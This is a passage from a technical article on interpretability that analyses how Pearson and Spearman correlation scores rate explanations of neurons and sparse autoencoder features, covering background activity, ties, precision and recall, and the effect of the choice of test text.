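Many explanations describe only when a unit fires. The explanation "legal terms", for example, gives a simulator little reason to predict 9 for one legal term and 3 for another. If a simulator finds every firing but predicts the same value for all of them, its correlation follows the simple formula mentioned earlier in connection with saturation.

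Let the unit's firings have average strength $m$ and standard deviation $\kappa m$, and let its activation be 0 elsewhere. The simulator predicts 1 on the firings and 0 elsewhere. Over all tokens:

- The true activations have average $pm$ and average square $pm^2(1+\kappa^2)$, so their variance is $pm^2(1-p+\kappa^2)$.
- The predictions have average $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$.
- The average product is $pm$, so the covariance is $pm - p \cdot pm = pm(1-p)$.

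The squared correlation is the squared covariance divided by the two variances:

$$r^2 = \frac{p^2m^2(1-p)^2}{pm^2(1-p+\kappa^2)\;p(1-p)} = \frac{1-p}{(1-p)+\kappa^2}.$$

The ratio $\kappa$ is the coefficient of variation (CV). The average strength $m$ cancels, and the firing rate hardly matters either if the unit is rarely active.

| $\kappa$ (CV of firing strength) | $r$ for rare firing | $r^2$ |
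|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.2 |

A unit whose firings have strength 4 half the time and 12 the other half has $\kappa = 0.5$. If strengths follow an exponential distribution, with many weak firings and fewer and fewer strong ones, $\kappa$ is 1. If a fifth of the firings are equally strong and the rest are close to zero, $\kappa$ is about 2.

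It is unclear what counts as firing for that last unit. A simulator that predicts all of its firings equally scores 0.45, while one that predicts only the strong fifth scores close to 1. The researcher could reasonably call the weak firings background activity, in which case the second simulator finds every firing. Computing the correlation doesn't require deciding what counts as firing, but in effect the score favors the simulator that leaves out the weak firings.

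To tell whether a score of 0.71 reflects unequal strengths or missed firings, a researcher could plot the true activations against the simulated ones or compute the correlation on active tokens alone.

### Background activity

In the derivation above, we assumed that the unit outputs exactly 0 when it isn't firing. But many units' activations fluctuate around a low level on ordinary text, and the explanation doesn't describe these small changes.

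If the background were constant, it would have no effect, because the correlation ignores offsets. What matters is how much it varies. Suppose all firings have the same strength, which exceeds the average background by $g$, and the background activations have a standard deviation of $\eta g$. The simulator again predicts 1 on every firing and 0 elsewhere. The gap between firings and background contributes $p(1-p)g^2$ to the variance of the true activations, and the simulator captures all of it. The variation within the background adds $(1-p)\eta^2g^2$, and the simulator captures none of that. So

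$$r^2 = \frac{p(1-p)g^2}{p(1-p)g^2 + (1-p)\eta^2g^2} = \frac{p}{p+\eta^2}.$$

Now the firing rate matters a great deal.

| Firing rate | $\eta$ = 5% | $\eta$ = 10% | $\eta$ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 1% | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 0.1% | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

In the middle cell, each background token typically deviates by only a tenth of the firing strength, or a hundredth when squared. But there are 99 background tokens for each firing, so together they account for half of the variance. A person looking at a plot of this unit would see ten tall spikes above a low, fuzzy baseline and would probably call an explanation that predicted all ten excellent, but that explanation scores 0.71.

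The 1% row has the same values as the table for unequal strengths because this formula has $\eta^2/p$ where the other has $\kappa^2$ (apart from a factor of $1-p$). At a firing rate of 1%, a background of 10% lowers the limit as much as firing strengths with $\kappa = 1$ do. A unit with both problems has a limit of about 0.58.

These limits apply only to a simulator that predicts two values. The same text always produces the same background activity, so a sufficiently detailed explanation could predict some of it. For example, the explanation might add that the unit is slightly more active in formal writing. Because there are so many background tokens, predicting this slight tendency correctly could considerably raise the score of a rarely firing unit.

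These tendencies are hard to detect from the explainer's input, though, because its integer scale rounds anything below about a twentieth of the unit's maximum to 0. The score uses the original activations, which keep all of these small values.

### Exact zeros in features, small values in neurons

Sparse autoencoder features usually have no background activity, because their ReLU makes them exactly 0 on most tokens. GPT-2's neurons use GELU, a smoother activation function that turns negative inputs into small negative outputs, no lower than about −0.17. So a GPT-2 neuron is rarely exactly 0, and its output usually varies a little from token to token.

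Even ReLU neurons are zero less often than sparse autoencoder features. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on a small language model with one layer of 512 ReLU neurons. On the random excerpts in their test, an average of 88% of feature activations were exactly zero, compared with 54% of neuron activations. The 88% is surprisingly low, since the paper also reports that features typically fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million. The comparison with neurons is probably more reliable than the absolute figures.

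This suggests that correlation scores somewhat favour features over neurons, regardless of how good the explanations are. That is an inference from the formulas above, and none of these papers tests it. Suppose a feature and a neuron both fire on the same 1% of tokens with equal strength, and one explanation identifies every firing of both. If the neuron also has a background of 10%, the feature scores 1 and the neuron 0.71. This effect could explain some of the advantage that Cunningham and colleagues found for features over neurons.

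The way correlation treats zeros and near-zero values is unlikely to fully explain why features score higher than neurons. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, co-author Adam Jermyn rated features and neurons by hand, without knowing which were which. His rubric did not use correlation. It included how consistent the activations were with a proposed interpretation, and the maximum score was 14. Across samples from all levels of activation, the median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Much of a neuron's low-level activity may also be meaningful. If the neuron responds weakly to several other kinds of text, an explanation that omits them is incomplete and deserves a lower score.

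Exact zeros don't guarantee that a feature's nonzero activations will fit its explanation. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature's weaker activations fitted the proposed interpretation less well than its stronger ones. When they reweighted their test to resemble ordinary text, many features' scores fell close to zero, while neurons' scores fell less. Whether features or neurons score higher, and by how much, may therefore depend on the test text.

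One could measure the effect of background activity by setting every neuron activation below some threshold to 0 and rescoring the same simulations. If the scores rose sharply, that would mean background activity had caused much of the gap. The threshold would have to be the same fraction of each neuron's maximum activation, or be chosen in some other way that doesn't depend on the scores.

### Ties and rank correlation

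Ties, or exactly equal values, are common in simulation tests. A feature's true activations tie at 0 on nearly every token. Simulators add more ties because they mostly choose the same few integers. In Bricken and colleagues' test, Claude writes one integer from 0 to 9 for each token, and Xu and colleagues' image simulator produces only 0 and 1.

The Pearson correlation needs no special rule for ties, because tokens with equal or nearly equal activations enter the formula with equal or nearly equal values. Rounding predictions to integers barely lowers the score by itself. If firing strengths spread evenly between 0 and 10, perfect predictions rounded to the nearest integer would still correlate with the true strengths at about 0.995, even on active tokens alone. The score drops seriously only when a simulator uses far fewer values than it could, as in the limit for unequal strengths.

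The Spearman correlation is a common alternative that uses the order of values instead of their size. It replaces each value by its rank, from 1 for the smallest to $n$ for the largest, and computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Tied values share the average of the ranks they occupy. Ranks are useful here because a simulator's scale is arbitrary and may not be linear, and ranks don't change under a nonlinear distortion that preserves order. They also prevent a few enormous activations from dominating the result.

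But ranks ignore the size of the differences between values. The step from an activation of 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as the step from 7 to 8 if no other values lie between. This severely distorts the score for a unit with background activity. Suppose the simulator in the 1,000-token example predicts all ten firings perfectly, but the unit's 990 zeros are replaced with tiny values that are all different.

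| True activations on the 990 inactive tokens | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| All exactly 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All different, within 0.001 of 0 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

With exact zeros, the 990 inactive tokens all share the rank 495.5, and the simulator's 990 zeros share it too. Once the zeros become tiny distinct values, the true ranks run from 1 to 990, while the simulator's predictions still tie. The Spearman correlation now depends mostly on an ordering about which the explanation says nothing. For large $n$ it is

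$$\sqrt{3p(1-p)},$$

which is 0.52 at a firing rate of 10%, 0.17 at 1% and 0.05 at 0.1%.

Oikarinen and colleagues found that Spearman performs very badly in practice. They again tested whether right explanations outscore wrong ones, this time on units such as the final neurons of an image classifier, which each stand for one class. The area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over several models and datasets, was highest for Pearson (0.8765) and lowest for Spearman (0.0853) among all the measures. These figures describe how well each measure ranks explanations, not how well true and simulated activations correlate.

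Spearman correlation also failed two simpler checks in the same paper. In one, the researchers randomly deleted half of the inputs that a correct explanation marks as positive, and in the other, they randomly added enough false positives to double the number of positives. Either change makes the explanation worse, so its score should fall.

| Measure | Score fell after deletions | Score fell after additions |
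|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 99.4% of units | 99.9% of units |
| Spearman | 64.1% of units | 49.2% of units |

The researchers counted a fall only if it exceeded 0.001, and required more than 90% to pass. They say Spearman correlation fails because most inputs neither activate the unit nor contain the concept, and these inputs largely determine its score.

The formula above suggests another reason for the poor ranking of explanations. A perfect explanation of a unit that fires on 0.1% of inputs can't get a Spearman score above about 0.05 if the unit's other activations are all different, whereas a concept that covers 10% of inputs can reach 0.52. A wrong but broad explanation can therefore beat the right one even if it correlates only weakly with the unit's background activity. This is conjecture about these particular results, but it fits Oikarinen and colleagues' finding that Spearman's figure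 rose to 0.3418 when half of the test consisted of highly activating inputs.

Statisticians know this problem from other fields. Rainfall records and insurance claims also have many exact zeros along with some continuous positive values. Arends, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data*, prove that the zeros shrink the range of values that Spearman's measure can take. If the two series have shares $z_1$ and $z_2$ of zeros, the highest attainable value is

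$$1 - \max(z_1^3, z_2^3).$$

With 99% zeros in both, the attainable maximum is about 0.03 and the minimum is −0.0003. Arends and colleagues therefore argue that the estimated value alone can't show how strong an association is and should be compared with its attainable bounds. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025) derives bounds for whole-number data, which are more like a simulator's integers.

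These bounds don't carry over directly to simulation scores. Arends and colleagues define Spearman's measure through the probability that two pairs of observations agree in their order, without adjusting for ties. The version in interpretability software divides by the standard deviations of the shared ranks, which are much smaller when most values tie, so the first row of the table above can reach 1.00 even with 99% zeros in both series. When only one series has the ties, the adjustment can't raise the maximum to 1.00. The two approaches then agree, because dividing the bound of 0.03 by the adjustment gives the same 0.17.

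Bricken and colleagues used Spearman as their main score and found that Pearson gave almost identical distributions, but their test avoided the conditions where these problems are worst. Both the features and the neurons in their model pass through a ReLU, so inactive tokens tie at exactly 0, and so do most of Claude's predictions. They also drew many excerpts from text on which the unit was active. The two measures are unlikely to agree as closely for GELU neurons on random text.

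How the simulator reports its predictions can matter as much as the type of unit. The original method averages the possible integers, weighted by the simulator's probabilities, so one inactive token might get a prediction of 0.02 and the next 0.03. These differences barely change the Pearson correlation, but they break ties between predictions, which affects Spearman. For a feature with exact zeros, the Spearman score can fall to 0.17 even when the simulator predicts every firing correctly. Rounding the predictions to integers would restore it to 1. Anyone who reports a Spearman score should therefore say whether they rounded the true activations, the predictions or both.

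### When one series never varies

Neither Pearson nor Spearman correlation is defined if either series is constant. This can happen in two ways, which require different remedies.

If a unit never fires in the test text, the correlation is undefined for every simulator, even one that correctly predicts 0 on every token. Bricken and colleagues collected 540 predictions for each unit. If a test used that many tokens of random text and firings were independent, a feature that fires on one token in a thousand would not fire at all in 58% of tests. Real firings tend to cluster in particular documents, so the true share would be higher. The only remedy is to test on more text or different text.

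The correlation is also undefined when the unit fires but the simulator predicts the same value everywhere, usually 0. The explanation might be too vague for the simulator to use, or it might describe something that never appears in the test. Oikarinen and colleagues describe a similar problem with human raters in their crowd-sourcing study. Most concepts are rare, so a small uniform sample of images is likely to contain no example of the concept. The labels are then all 0, and the correlation can't be estimated.

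Researchers have handled constant predictions differently. OpenAI's code can leave the score empty. Bricken and colleagues assign a score of zero, and note that this produces a visible bump at zero in their distribution of scores. Their rule makes sense when the unit does fire, because a constant prediction contains no information about when the unit fires, and after calibration it becomes the unit's average activation, which explains none of the variance.

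Dropping the undefined scores would inflate an explanation method's average by removing some of its worst failures. If 80 units have an average score of 0.5 and the simulator predicts a constant for another 20, the average is 0.5 without those 20 and 0.4 with them counted as zero. But assigning zero to a unit that was silent throughout would penalise the explanation for an uninformative test. It would be better to report constant predictions and silent units separately, with the number of units in each group.

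The rule also creates an abrupt jump in the score. For the unit that fires on 10 of 1,000 tokens, a simulator that predicts 0 everywhere except for a single 0.01 gets a correlation of 0.31 if the unit fires on that token and −0.003 if it doesn't. Changing the 0.01 to 10 or 0.0001 would not affect either result, because correlation ignores scale. Probability-weighted predictions are almost never exactly constant, so simulators that produce them will seldom trigger the rule and will instead be scored on minute differences in their confidence. Two laboratories could use the same explanations and the same simulator model and still get different numbers of zero scores, because one collects integers and the other collects probabilities.

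### Leaving out tokens on which a neuron cannot respond

Inactive tokens influence the score so much that it matters which of them the test includes. Xu and colleagues had to make this choice for LLaVA 1.5, which processes each image as a series of visual tokens alongside the text. They classify some neurons as visual, some as text and some as multi-modal. For a visual neuron they compute the correlation on visual tokens only, and for a text neuron on text tokens only. They reason that a visual neuron doesn't respond to text, so a correlation there would be meaningless. For a multi-modal neuron they compute the two correlations separately and average them.

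An invented test with 500 visual and 500 text tokens illustrates the effect of the exclusion. A visual neuron fires equally strongly on 50 of the visual tokens and does not fire on any of the text tokens.

| Simulator | All 1,000 tokens | 500 visual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts 1 on every visual token and 0 on all text | 0.23 | Undefined |
| Predicts 1 on 80 visual tokens, 40 of them correct | 0.61 | 0.58 |

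The simulator in the top row uses only the fact that the neuron responds to images. Including the text tokens would give it a score of 0.23, higher than the average of 0.160 that Xu and colleagues report for their visual neurons. Leaving them out removes this advantage and barely lowers the more specific simulator's score. Averaging the two correlations for multi-modal neurons has a similar benefit, because predicting that a neuron is generally more active on images than on words then does not raise the score.

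Excluding text tokens can, however, hide errors in an explanation. If a visual neuron responds to pictures of people, the explanation "people" may lead a reader to expect activity on the word "people" too, and testing on visual tokens alone can't show that this expectation is wrong. It is also only approximately true that visual neurons don't respond to text. Xu and colleagues classify a neuron from the 50 samples that activate it most, and treat a sample as purely visual if it has more than four visual tokens with activations above 2, on a scale from 0 to 10, and no more than two text tokens above 3. A neuron can meet these criteria in every sample while responding quite strongly to one or two words in each, and those words would not count toward its score as a visual neuron.

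## How the score charges for explanations that are too broad or too narrow

An explanation that is too broad predicts activity on tokens where the unit is inactive, and one that is too narrow misses tokens where the unit is active. If a unit seldom fires, and both its activity and the predictions are treated as simply on or off, the correlation is roughly the square root of precision times recall. An explanation that catches every firing but predicts twice as many as occur therefore scores about 0.71, the same as one that catches only half of the firings and makes no false predictions.

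### Two wrong explanations with the same score

Bills and colleagues examined a neuron that responds to the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". According to their credits, Leo Gao discovered it and was the first on the team to notice that explanations were too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that an explanation predicting activity on every "stop" got a high simulation score for this neuron.

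The research group EleutherAI uses a similar example in a 2024 post. A feature fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "stop" occurs 40 times in 100,000 tokens: 10 times after "don't", 10 after "won't", 10 after "can't" and 10 elsewhere, so the feature fires 20 times.

| Explanation | Correct predictions | False alarms | Missed firings | Precision | Recall | $r$ |
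|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| "stop" | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "can't" | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Precision is the share of the explanation's predicted firings that actually occur, and recall is the share of the feature's actual firings that the explanation predicts.

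The second and third rows tie because their explanations leave about the same squared error. If the feature outputs 1 when it fires, predicting its average on every token gives a total squared error of about 20, nearly all of it from the 20 firings. Someone who knows only that the feature is related to "stop" does best to predict 0.5 on every "stop", which is off by 0.5 on 40 tokens and gives an error of $40 \times 0.25 = 10$. Someone who knows only about "don't" predicts 10 firings exactly and misses the other 10, which also gives an error of about 10. Each explanation accounts for about half the variance, so its correlation is about the square root of a half, or 0.71.

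### Why the correlation approaches this average

Write $C$ for the number of correctly predicted firings, $F$ for false alarms, $M$ for missed firings and $Q$ for quiet tokens, on which the explanation correctly predicts no activity. When both series contain only zeros and ones, the Pearson correlation simplifies to

$$r = \frac{CQ - FM}{\sqrt{(C+F)(C+M)(Q+F)(Q+M)}}.$$

Statisticians call this the phi coefficient, and in machine learning it is the Matthews correlation coefficient. For a rarely firing unit, $Q$ is far larger than the other three counts. Dividing the top and bottom by $Q$ gives

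$$r = \frac{C - FM/Q}{\sqrt{(C+F)(C+M)(1+F/Q)(1+M/Q)}}.$$

As $Q$ grows, every fraction with $Q$ underneath shrinks to zero, leaving

$$r \to \frac{C}{\sqrt{(C+F)(C+M)}} = \sqrt{\frac{C}{C+F} \times \frac{C}{C+M}} = \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}.$$

This is the geometric mean of precision and recall. Crall (2023) proves this in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, whose 2026 revision adds a version verified in the proof-checking language Lean. Crall had object detection in mind, where the number of boxes that a program correctly leaves undrawn is practically infinite. Ecologists had noted the same limit earlier when measuring how often two species occur together. They didn't want the result to depend on how many of the surveyed sites had neither species. In a simulation test, the equivalent of those sites is text unrelated to the unit. Another 100,000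 tokens without a single "stop" would leave all the scores in the table practically unchanged.

When precision and recall are far apart, their geometric mean falls less than the F1 score, a common alternative that uses the harmonic mean. If only one "stop" in ten followed "don't" or "won't", which is probably closer to real English, the explanation "stop" would have a precision of 0.1. Its correlation would be 0.32, which is still low, and its F1 score would be 0.18. The formula for the geometric mean treats precision and recall identically, so the bias toward recall that EleutherAI and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* both attribute to simulation scoring must come from somewhere else, most likely from test text that over-represents the unit's strongest excerpts.

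The symmetry also depends on the firings being equally strong. Suppose the feature's activation is 8 after "don't" and 2 after "won't". The narrow explanation "stop after don't" then scores 0.97, although it misses half of the firings, while "stop" scores 0.61. If the two strengths are swapped, the narrow explanation scores only 0.24. A narrow explanation's loss in score therefore depends on how much of the feature's activation it leaves out, which the number of missed firings may not reflect.

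### False alarms and the firing rate

On text drawn at random, a small rate of false alarms can ruin the score of a rarely firing unit. Let $p$ be the firing rate and $f$ the share of inactive tokens on which the simulator predicts activity. If the simulator catches every firing, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\text{precision} \times (1-f)}.$$

The expression for $r$ is exact. The table shows $r$ for a simulator that predicts activation on every token where the neuron fires and on 1% of the tokens where it doesn't.

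| Firing rate | Firings in 100,000 tokens | False alarms | Precision | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 900 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 990 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 999 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The simulator recognises inactive tokens equally well in every row. Its false alarms stay at roughly 1,000 while the number of firings falls, until there are a hundred false alarms for each firing.

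Unlike false alarms, missed firings lower the score by about the same amount whatever the firing rate. A simulator that misses 1% of firings and raises no false alarms scores about 0.995 in every row. For a unit that fires on 0.1% of tokens, a 1% false-alarm rate alone lowers the score to 0.30, while a simulator with no false alarms would have to miss 91% of the firings to score that low. To reach 0.9 on that unit with full recall, a simulator can raise a false alarm on at most about one inactive token in 4,300. For a unit that fires on 10% of tokens, the limit is one in 44.

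This seems like the right way to score an explanation that people will use to predict when a unit fires, since at a precision of 0.09 about ten in eleven predicted firings are wrong. But the simulator may cause some of those false alarms. If it misreads a clear explanation on 1% of tokens, the explanation loses most of its score when the unit is rare but very little when it is common. Comparing the average scores of rare and common units can therefore mislead, even when the explanations are equally good.

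Precision measured on a specially assembled test can also be misleading. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports an average precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.64 for its explanations. It attributes the low recall to explanations that mainly reflect the top activating examples, while the test also includes weaker ones. These numbers make the explanations look too narrow. But if half of the test cases were active, which would roughly fit the reported accuracy of 0.74, the false-alarm rate would be about 11%. If that rate held on ordinary text, precision for a feature that fires on 1% of the text would be about 0.05, and the same explanation would look much too broad.

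### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether different metrics penalise both explanations that are too broad and explanations that are too narrow. They compared 18 metrics, including those used by earlier evaluation methods and some standard statistics that nobody had tried on neuron explanations. To motivate the test, they use the example of a neuron that responds to pets and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. They give the recall, precision and intersection over union (the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the explanation, divided by the number that do either). The correlations can be calculated from the formula for zeros and ones.

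| Explanation | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Undefined |

Recall gives "pet" and "animal" the same score, and precision gives "pet", "dog" and "cat" the same score. Intersection over union scores "pet" highest, and so does correlation if the constant predictions for "animal" count as a score of zero.

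The two tests that Spearman correlation failed turn this idea into a general procedure. The missing-labels test deletes half of a correct explanation's positive labels to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of positive labels to imitate one that is too broad. If $m$ of the $n$ inputs have a positive label, the test adds one to each of the others with probability $m/(n-m)$. For a concept present in 1% of inputs, this is a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

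Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1 before applying their threshold of 0.001, and a metric had to pass on both real units and idealised ones. The real units came from eight settings, with these results for correlation:

| Model and test data | Units | Score fell, missing labels | Score fell, extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16, ImageNet photographs | 1,400 output units | 99.92% | 99.92% |
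| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2,048 hidden neurons | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-18, Places365 scenes | 365 output units | 99.14% | 99.42% |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 512 hidden neurons | 100% | 100% |
| Concept bottleneck model, CUB200 birds | 112 concept units | 100% | 100% |
| Linear probes on CLIP, CUB200 | 112 probes | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 small, web text | 500 output units | 97.47% | 100% |
| GPT-2 XL, web text | 500 output units | 98.74% | 100% |
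| Average | | 99.41% | 99.92% |

CLIP is a model that matches images with text, and a linear probe is a weighted sum of its outputs trained to detect one concept. The correct explanation of an output unit is the class or token it predicts. The hidden neurons have no known explanation, so the researchers used the label that best overlapped the top 0.5% of each neuron's activations. Those labels may describe the neurons poorly, but damaging them still lowered every correlation.

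The idealised units output exactly 1 when their concept is present and 0 otherwise. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of 500,000 inputs at each of five firing rates, and the correlation fell by more than the threshold in every simulation. The next table gives the average falls on the 0-to-1 scale and the correlations they imply.

| Firing rate | Fall, missing labels | Implied $r$ | Fall, extra labels | Implied $r$ |
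|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | 0.2111 | 0.58 | 0.4777 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.1559 | 0.69 | 0.1667 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 0.1474 | 0.71 | 0.1483 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 0.1466 | 0.71 | 0.1465 | 0.71 |
| 0.01% | 0.1479 | 0.70 | 0.1461 | 0.71 |

A fall of about 0.147 in the rescaled score means that the correlation $r$ fell by about 0.293, from 1 to 0.71. The rescaled score is $(r+1)/2$, which converts the range −1 to 1 into 0 to 1 and so halves every fall in $r$. The correlation of 0.71 matches the geometric mean of precision and recall when one is one half and the other is 1. The top row departs from this because its unit isn't rare. The unit fires on half of all inputs, so doubling the number of positive labels marks nearly every input as positive, and the correlation falls almost to zero.

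Correlation stays stable at low firing rates, unlike many of the metrics that failed. One such metric is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen firing input gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen non-firing one. When the researchers doubled the labels of a unit that fires on 0.1% of inputs, its AUC fell by only 0.0008, because 99.9% of the non-firing inputs still had the right label. Accuracy has the same problem. Recall never falls when labels are added, and precision stays the same on average when they are removed. Only correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union and the area under the precision-recall curve passed every test, but correlation failed the extra-labels test when half of the test inputs came from the unit's strongest activations.

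Randomly changing labels is a crude model of a bad explanation, because real explanations usually err systematically. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on an ImageNet classifier with real categories. They replaced each concept with either the next broader category in WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy, or its largest subcategory. The correlation fell for 99.58% of units with the broader category and for all units with the narrower one. Varying the proportion of labels removed or added made little difference.

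The threshold for passing is low, though. A metric passes if it falls by slightly more than 0.001, even if the differences between competing explanations are much larger, and the researchers call passing necessary but not sufficient. The tests also start with the best available explanation and make it worse, so they don't show whether a metric would rank that explanation above hundreds of unrelated ones.

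### Ranking explanations of known units

Oikarinen and colleagues used the ranking test in which Spearman correlation came last. The test covered more than a million pairs of units and explanations, using units whose correct explanation they already knew. Each metric's summary score is the area under a precision-recall curve calculated over all those pairs. One of the competing metrics has the same name, but it is calculated over the inputs for a single pair.

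| Metric | Average over 10 settings | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.8765 | 1.6 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.8666 | 2.3 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.8406 | 3.9 |
| F1 and intersection over union | 0.8140 | 6.7 |
| Precision | 0.8039 | 7.9 |
| Recall | 0.6722 | 11.3 |

F1 and intersection over union share a row because they always rank explanations in the same order. The researchers suggest that correlation and cosine similarity do better because they use the full range of activations. F1 needs a threshold to decide which activations count as firing, and it is hard to find one that suits every unit.

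Correlation came first or second in nine of the ten settings and third in the other, but the settings differed widely in difficulty, which is lost in the averages. Correlation scored 0.9998 for the output units of an ImageNet classifier and only 0.4683 for the linear probes on bird photographs. In three settings the researchers replaced the true labels with estimates from SigLIP, which like CLIP compares images with text, and in all three the area under the precision-recall curve scored higher than correlation. Those three settings may be the most relevant to simulation scores, which also rely on a model's estimates.

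Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on this ranking, because most of the units are in final layers and may differ systematically from hidden units. The warning seems right, since training pushes an output unit toward one class or token, so it has a short correct explanation by design. A hidden neuron that responds to several unrelated things may have no such explanation, and we can't tell from the ranking which metric would best choose among several partial ones. They are more confident in the missing- and extra-labels results, which follow from the mathematics of rare concepts and don't depend on the type of unit.

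### One number for two kinds of error

There is a good case for using correlation on randomly drawn text. The score falls substantially when an explanation is much too broad or much too narrow, however rarely the unit fires. It doesn't require deciding what counts as firing, and it did better on average than the alternatives in the one large comparison on known units.

But you can't tell from a correlation of 0.71 whether an explanation is too broad or too narrow, and the two errors need opposite fixes. "Stop" needs more context, while "stop after don't" needs another case added. Someone who used "stop" to find text that activates the feature would retrieve many irrelevant passages. With "stop after don't", they would retrieve only relevant passages but miss half of the feature's activity.

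*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an informal check in which language models turned feature descriptions into regular expressions, which are exact text-search patterns. About half of the descriptions were nearly perfect, with F1 scores above 99.5%, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. The paper illustrates how this can happen with a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the dataset, the description "Tom" will get a perfect score even though it omits the condition.

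Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, found errors of both kinds in some of the highest-scoring explanations from OpenAI's original work. They took 300 neurons whose explanations had correlations of at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit each explanation and checked whether the neuron was active. To measure recall, they collected text on which the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the activating words fitted the explanation. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and was also active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

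The geometric mean of 0.64 and 0.50 is 0.57, well below 0.8. The comparison is only approximate, because Huang and colleagues used different text and counted any activation above zero as firing. An explanation that covered every strong activation would still have low recall if the neuron also had many weak ones.

Measuring precision and recall separately therefore requires choosing a threshold again. It can also be expensive, because estimating a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of text. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* says precision is extremely expensive to evaluate with GPT-4 as the simulator, and uses a cheaper method that describes each feature as a set of short token patterns. With that method, the paper compared ordinary ReLU autoencoders with a TopK design, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations on each token. Explanations of the TopK features had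 more than 1.5 times the recall of the ReLU explanations and a little over 0.9 times the precision. The geometric mean of those two ratios is about 1.16, so a correlation score would probably have been moderately higher for TopK, without showing that its precision was lower.

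## How the choice of test text changes the score

The correlation formula works on any text, and the researcher's choice of text can greatly change the score. An explanation that leads to false alarms on 1% of inactive tokens can score 0.10 on random text and 0.99 on a test in which the unit is active half of the time. Bills and colleagues used top-and-random sampling, which makes it practical to test units that rarely fire but also gives overly broad explanations much higher scores than they would get on ordinary text.

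### Rare units on random text

Five random excerpts of 64 tokens contain 320 tokens. If a unit fires on one token in 10,000, and its firings are independent, the chance that it never fires in those excerpts is

$$0.9999^{320} \approx 0.97.$$

In 97% of such tests, every explanation of the unit gets an undefined score. This happens in 73% of tests for a unit that fires on one token in 1,000, and in 4% for a unit that fires on one token in 100.

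Using more text would solve this, but a 95% chance of seeing even one firing of the one-in-10,000 unit requires about 30,000 tokens, or 470 excerpts. One firing is still a poor test, because the score would depend almost entirely on a single token. Twenty firings would take about 200,000 tokens. At July 2024 prices, EleutherAI estimated that simulating five examples for each of a million features would cost $96,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At that rate, 470 examples for each feature would cost about $9 million.

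According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills's team had difficulty with random text mainly because neurons fire rarely. Another reason was that many neurons are polysemantic and may have no short explanation. The team still wanted to know whether its method would work on units with a single meaning, if someone found a way to isolate them. The excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly are a rough substitute for such a unit, since they are more likely to share one theme than all the excerpts that activate it.

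A top-and-random test takes half its excerpts from those that activate the unit most strongly and half from random text. Lee and colleagues put the original corpus at 60,000 excerpts. If the strong half of the test comes from the top 20, these excerpts make up half of the test but only one in 3,000 of the corpus.

### False alarms in a top-and-random test

As before, a simulator that catches every firing has a correlation of $\sqrt{\text{precision} \times (1-f)}$, where $f$ is the share of inactive tokens on which it raises a false alarm. Its precision depends on how often the unit fires in the test text. In random text, that rate is roughly the unit's firing rate in the corpus. In a top-and-random test, the rate depends on how the researcher built the test. If the unit fires on half of the test tokens and $f$ is 1%, then $r = \sqrt{0.990 \times 0.99} \approx 0.99$. The score is the same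 whether the unit normally fires on one token in ten or one in ten million, because the calculation no longer includes its firing rate in the corpus.

That calculation applies to tests that give each image or passage a single activation. In a token-by-token test, a highly activating excerpt may contain only one active token, in which case well under half of the test's tokens are active. The next table shows the same simulator on five top excerpts and five random ones, each with 64 tokens. It assumes that all firings are equally strong and that none occur in the random excerpts.

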